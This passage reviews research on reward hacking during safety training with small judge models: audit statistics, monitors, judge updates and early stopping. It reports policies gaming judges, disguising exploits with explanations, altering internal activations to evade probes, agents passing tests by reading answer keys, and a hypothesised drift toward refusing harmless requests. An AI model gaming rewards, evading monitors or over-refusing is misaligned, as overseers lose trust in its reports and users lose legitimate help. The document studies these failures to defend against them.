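Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of weak-to-strong learning on safety data in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They trained a weak model on human preferences between pairs of answers, had it relabel other pairs, and trained a stronger model on the new labels. Two of their four set-ups used reinforcement learning to train the stronger model. The answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two public datasets of preferences about safety and helpfulness.

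The study looked for cases in which the strong model confidently preferred the wrong answer while the weak model was unsure. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the strong model scored the better answer below 0.4 while the weak model scored it between 0.4 and 0.6. The study calls these cases "blind-spot deception", although the measure detects confident mistakes, not intent to deceive. They were most strongly associated with how much the strong model's scores varied. A stronger model trained by a small judge may therefore not only copy the judge's confident mistakes but also become confidently wrong where the judge was merely uncertain.

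Debate is untested as a way to train for safety. A critic might help a small judge by pointing out a dangerous step in an answer that opens with a refusal. But if the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, it could also learn to exaggerate the risk of harmless answers. A judge that accepted those exaggerations would produce more false alarms, and the policy could learn to refuse harmless requests. This is a real concern because the Qwen3-4B judge checked answers for itself less often once a critic was present.

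## How can a team detect and limit judge exploitation during training?

In most experiments on judge exploitation, researchers have the correct labels and can see when a policy starts to exploit its judge. A team doing safety training usually has no such labels. It has to use the reward, the policy's answers and other models' assessments of those answers to work out whether a rising reward means better behaviour.

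### Warning signs

The most direct check is to score a sample of the policy's answers with a reference judge. If the reward keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. In one *Rubric Dropout* run on medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. This check fails when both judges have the same weakness, as happened with Liu and colleagues' policy, which invented usage rules.

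A sudden drop in answer length, like the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw, is easy to spot. But answers can get shorter for reasons other than exploitation, as Lee and colleagues found when their reward gave the policy no credit for detail. A policy can also fool a judge with answers of ordinary length, so a steady average length is weak evidence that the judge isn't being exploited.

A team needs to count refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and preferably for each topic, because an overall rate can hide concentrated refusals like those Yue and Vance found.

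Rewards bunching near the maximum can also be a sign of exploitation. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a fixed reward model of the same size. Around step 120, the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy collapsed. In a comparison run where accuracy did not collapse, the average reward was about 0.5. In safety training, this sign is weak on harmful prompts, because a plain refusal legitimately earns the maximum reward. It is more informative on harmless prompts when the reward includes a helpfulness score.

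If the judge writes explanations, tracking their length is also useful. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's evaluations became much shorter as the policy learned to manipulate it. Most small guard models return only a label and a probability, so this check doesn't apply to them.

### What a clean audit proves

People can check the judge directly by labelling a random sample of the answers it passed. Suppose a team samples 200 passes and finds no harmful answer. If the true share of harmful answers among all passes is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

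$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1.5% of the passes are harmful. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same figure and is easier to remember.

That limit can still allow many harmful answers. A run like Lee and colleagues' produces 76,800 rollouts, about 30,700 of them to harmful prompts. If the judge passed 30,000 of these, a clean audit would be compatible with nearly 450 rewarded harmful answers, and with nearly 15,000 harmful answers among a million passed in a deployed product. To lower the limit to 0.1%, people would have to label 2,995 passed answers and find none harmful.

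The calculation assumes the annotators recognise every harmful answer. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%. It also assumes the team draws answers individually. Labelling all eight rollouts from 25 prompts also produces 200 labels, but they carry less information because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

An audit covers only the training period it sampled, so a clean result at step 100 does not show that step 300 is clean. Repeating the audit helps, but each repeat can also miss a problem. Over ten independent audits, the chance that at least one 95% upper confidence limit is too low can reach 40%.

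### Tuning a judge on too few examples

A small labelled set is even less reliable if the team also uses it to improve the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a closed commercial model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge exactly matched the reference labels on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

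These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge's scores on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is a likely cause, but chance could account for some of the drop. Even for a fixed judge with no tuning, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 52% to 96%. The labels also came from different sources, with senior engineers scoring the first 15 directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelling the rest.

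Four rounds of changes to the scoring criteria never raised agreement across all 54 directories above the original instructions' 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories.

Another of Wahi's failures came from the program around the judge. An automatic optimiser replaced the judge's criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning readable scores. The program silently substituted a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser kept the broken instructions. A reward program that treats an unreadable verdict as a pass would have a similar flaw, which a policy could learn to exploit. Counting unreadable verdicts separately is a simple precaution.

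Wahi also recommends adding test cases that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came by accident from a contract test in which agents that could read the stored answer keys passed all 47 cases, including one whose expected answer made no sense. Without access to the keys, they passed 68.1% of the cases.

### Revealing exploits with prompt optimisation

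A team can look for exploits before spending money on reinforcement learning. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised a model's instructions and left its weights unchanged. They used GEPA, which gives a strong model a batch of answers with their rewards and asks it to rewrite the instructions so that the next batch earns more. After many rounds, the team can read the best instructions to see what the reward encourages.

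The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B to write answers and three frontier models to revise the instructions. In the task closest to judging, the model had to link words into a chain and then list possible faults in its own links. A grader model scored the whole response, including the list of faults, so listing a fault could lower the reward, and the exploit was to stop listing them.

When the model exploited a reward often, the optimised instructions usually described how. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning, because these exploits are too simple to need reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model that writes the answers as optimising instructions did. Deleting the instructions that described the exploit reduced exploitation and raised the score on what the researchers wanted.

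The method can miss exploits. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The frontier models tended not to suggest exploits until the researchers explicitly asked for them. A few prompts also caused exploitation without describing it.

Before a safety run, a team could optimise instructions against its guard model in the same way. If the policy scored best when instructed to open with a refusal and then comply, that would reveal the refusal-phrase shortcut. The team could then measure how often the untrained policy writes such answers, which is the other half of the exposure calculation by Lyu and colleagues. Biddulph and Carroll did not test guard models, and a frontier model might decline to write instructions that produce harmful answers.

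### Penalising or filtering suspicious answers

Some exploits will get past these checks, so a team may also add a *monitor*, a second model that looks for exploitation while training is under way. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared ways of using one. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, each with a flaw in its reward:

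- In programming, the policy could replace the function that tested its code.
- In medical chat, wrongly agreeing with the patient's suggested diagnosis earned half the reward of a correct answer.
- In biography writing, the reward gave extra weight to the number of facts, whether true or invented.

They ran each set-up with ten random seeds. Without a monitor, every run on the standard programming problems ended in exploitation.

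The monitor was either a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, or a general model that reads the answer, usually Qwen3-235B. The simplest response was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flagged an answer, but most programming runs still ended in exploitation. The policy learned to make its exploits look innocent. It added an explanation after the code in 5% of exploits without a monitor and in 29% with Qwen3-235B as the monitor. Qwen3-235B had been instructed not to trust explanations.

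Random errors did less damage. The researchers simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These monitors did at least as well as the real ones because their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. In the 90% case, honest attempts earned more on average than exploits, so training could favor honesty. An exploit earned 3.5 points but drew a 3-point penalty 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more if it was right, which happened about 35% of the time. After the same penalty for false alarms on a tenth of honest attempts, the average was 1.25.

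Accuracy before training poorly predicted which general model would remain reliable as a judge during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B both started at about 85% accuracy, but the policy trained with GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, while the one trained with Qwen solved 12.7%. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen but hurt GLM. The four general models compared have between 235 billion and a trillion parameters, so the study provides no direct evidence about small judges.

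Evasion also worked against models that were not used in training. In three runs where Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other large models fell by 30% to 34%. A team relying on one of them as a reference judge would have missed much of the exploitation.

Stronger penalties stopped more exploitation but had side effects. With probes, they encouraged the policy to change its internal activations so that the probe no longer recognised the behaviour. In the harshest set-up, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing almost only wrong code. The alternative is *filtering*, which leaves flagged answers out of the update so that they are neither rewarded nor penalised. Filtering brought no benefit with general models. With probes, it removed the pressure to change activations, although some policies still exploited errors the probe had made from the start.

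Training on easier problems reduced exploitation with or without a monitor. Without one, 60% of the runs on an easy set ended in exploitation, compared with 100% on the hard set. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined these lessons. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more answers, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, filtered when using probes, and used a more capable general model. The table shows how much exploitation changed compared with training without a monitor.

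| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved set-up (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | general model | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | general model | no reduction | −86.2 |

The improved monitors made many false alarms. On a test set, the medical probe's new threshold caught 75% of exploits, up from 18%, but also flagged 48% of honest answers, up from 10%. The policy's performance fell by only 1.2 points, perhaps because filtering discards flagged honest answers without penalizing them.

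The team's preliminary runs on an earlier version of the programming task, published in December 2025, were more encouraging. They used three seeds per set-up, fewer than the later study, and lasted half as long. Penalties from a probe prevented exploitation in every run, and penalties from Claude Haiku 4.5 held it back even though Haiku was right only about half the time. Filtering was weaker, and two of the three runs filtered by Haiku ended in exploitation. Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points in the runs that ended in exploitation, which suggested evasion, but there were too few runs to be sure. The later study found clear evidence of evasion.

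Differences between the monitors probably explain much of the contrast. Haiku caught 85% to 95% of exploits but also raised many false alarms, while Qwen3-235B caught 67% before training. The earlier probe was also trained on examples of the programming exploit, whereas the later study's standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When the later study trained a probe on the exploit, that probe also suppressed the exploit. With new seeds, however, the policy still changed its activations.

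*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) also reports success in a programming task, where a monitor prepared from an earlier checkpoint kept exploitation low in all three seeds. A simple probe did about as well. Three seeds may be too few to show how often a policy evades such a monitor.

In safety training, a monitor could look for refusals followed by compliance, or for invented usage rules. It would need to read the answers that the guard confidently passes, which delegation leaves out. But if it flagged useful answers to borderline questions more often than refusals, penalizing flagged answers would teach the policy to refuse. Filtering them out would have a similar but milder effect, because it would remove useful answers from the comparison. None of these studies tested this.

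### Updating the judge

A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses for the whole run, so another option is to train it alongside the policy. Hong and colleagues did this for mathematics problems. At each step, a rule-based checker picked out a correct solution, a second model rewrote it to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original higher. The table shows the policies' percentage accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

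| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.7 | 20.7 |
| Updated reward model | 58.1 | 34.9 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.6 | 34.2 |

Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, and the model's accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7% throughout. But the updates depended on the checker, and 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Training with the checker alone worked almost as well.

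Safety has no equivalent checker for most answers. A plain refusal is a dependable example of a safe answer, and a team could create an unsafe example by having a model add harmful content to it. That would help with the refusal-phrase shortcut, but it would not supply examples of harm that nobody has thought of.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied joint training to safety. Three copies of a Qwen3 model took turns learning. One wrote attacks, the policy answered them, and the judge sorted the answers into unsafe, plain refusal, and safe and helpful. The share of attacks that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter policy fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% at 4 billion parameters, from 54.9% to 64.3% at 8 billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% at 14 billion.

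The two smaller judges still got more than a third of the answers wrong after training. Their training labels came from a vote among outside expert models, so the judges would learn any error those models shared. The researchers did not run a comparison with a fixed judge, so it is unclear whether updating the judge made the policy safer. They warn that a closed loop can amplify the judge's errors.

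A team can also search for weaknesses before it trains the policy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit a frozen reward model and a second to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The detector then reduces the reward for suspicious answers. This lowered exploitation through flattery, length and tricks in code, but the detector can only learn from exploits that the first model finds.

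A repair can also stop working as training continues. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy may respond to a better judge by changing or hiding its exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found an example outside language models, in a simulated glucose-monitoring task. A repaired reward worked at first but failed when a new policy trained on it for much longer than the repair had taken. Each update to the judge also changes what a given reward means, so a team needs a fixed reference judge to compare answers from early and late in training. Repeating Lee and colleagues' checks after every update would also be a heavy burden.

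### Combining several judges

Several judges are harder to exploit than one if they make different mistakes, and the less their mistakes overlap, the greater the gain. *UMM-RM* (2025) briefly reviews groups of reward models and reports that they generally make training more robust but require more computation.

Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and the reward program rejects anything that either guard flags. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 1% of harmful answers. If the second guard also misses half of what the first one misses, roughly the overlap Lee and colleagues found for Jev's confident errors, the pair misses 5%. In either case, if their false alarms are independent, the pair wrongly flags almost 10% of harmless answers, so the team could get a modest gain in safety along with more refusals.

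*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of small models as judges during training. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved primary-school mathematics problems, and the reward averaged the policy's own verdict with those of three other models, two of which had 3 billion parameters. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance's panel also kept the false alarms its members shared. Before combining judges, a team should therefore count how many of one judge's known errors the others repeat.

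### Stopping early

Stopping at the right time would have preserved the best policy in the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, but that time is hard to find. *EvalStop* (2026) compared stopping rules across many training jobs, some healthy and some with reward hacking.

| Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluation gets worse | 98.3% of stopped jobs were reward hacking; stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs |
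| Training loss levels off | caught 38.3% of reward-hacking jobs; stopped 24.7% of healthy jobs |
| Fixed point in training | stopped 64.5% of healthy jobs |

The training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at a similar point in healthy and unhealthy jobs. Outside evaluation worked well, but that result depends on the policy not having learned to fool the evaluation.

A stopping point that works for one training run may not work for the next. *SimHack* (2026) measured the step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploit the reward. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the prompts shifted that step considerably. Some policies that rarely exploited the reward before training reached that level sooner than others that had exploited it more often.

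Safety scores also fluctuate within a run. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs against WildGuard, stopping at the first bad result would have kept a much worse policy than the one the run eventually produced. A team can avoid this mistake by saving checkpoints and choosing among them later, provided people audit the chosen one.
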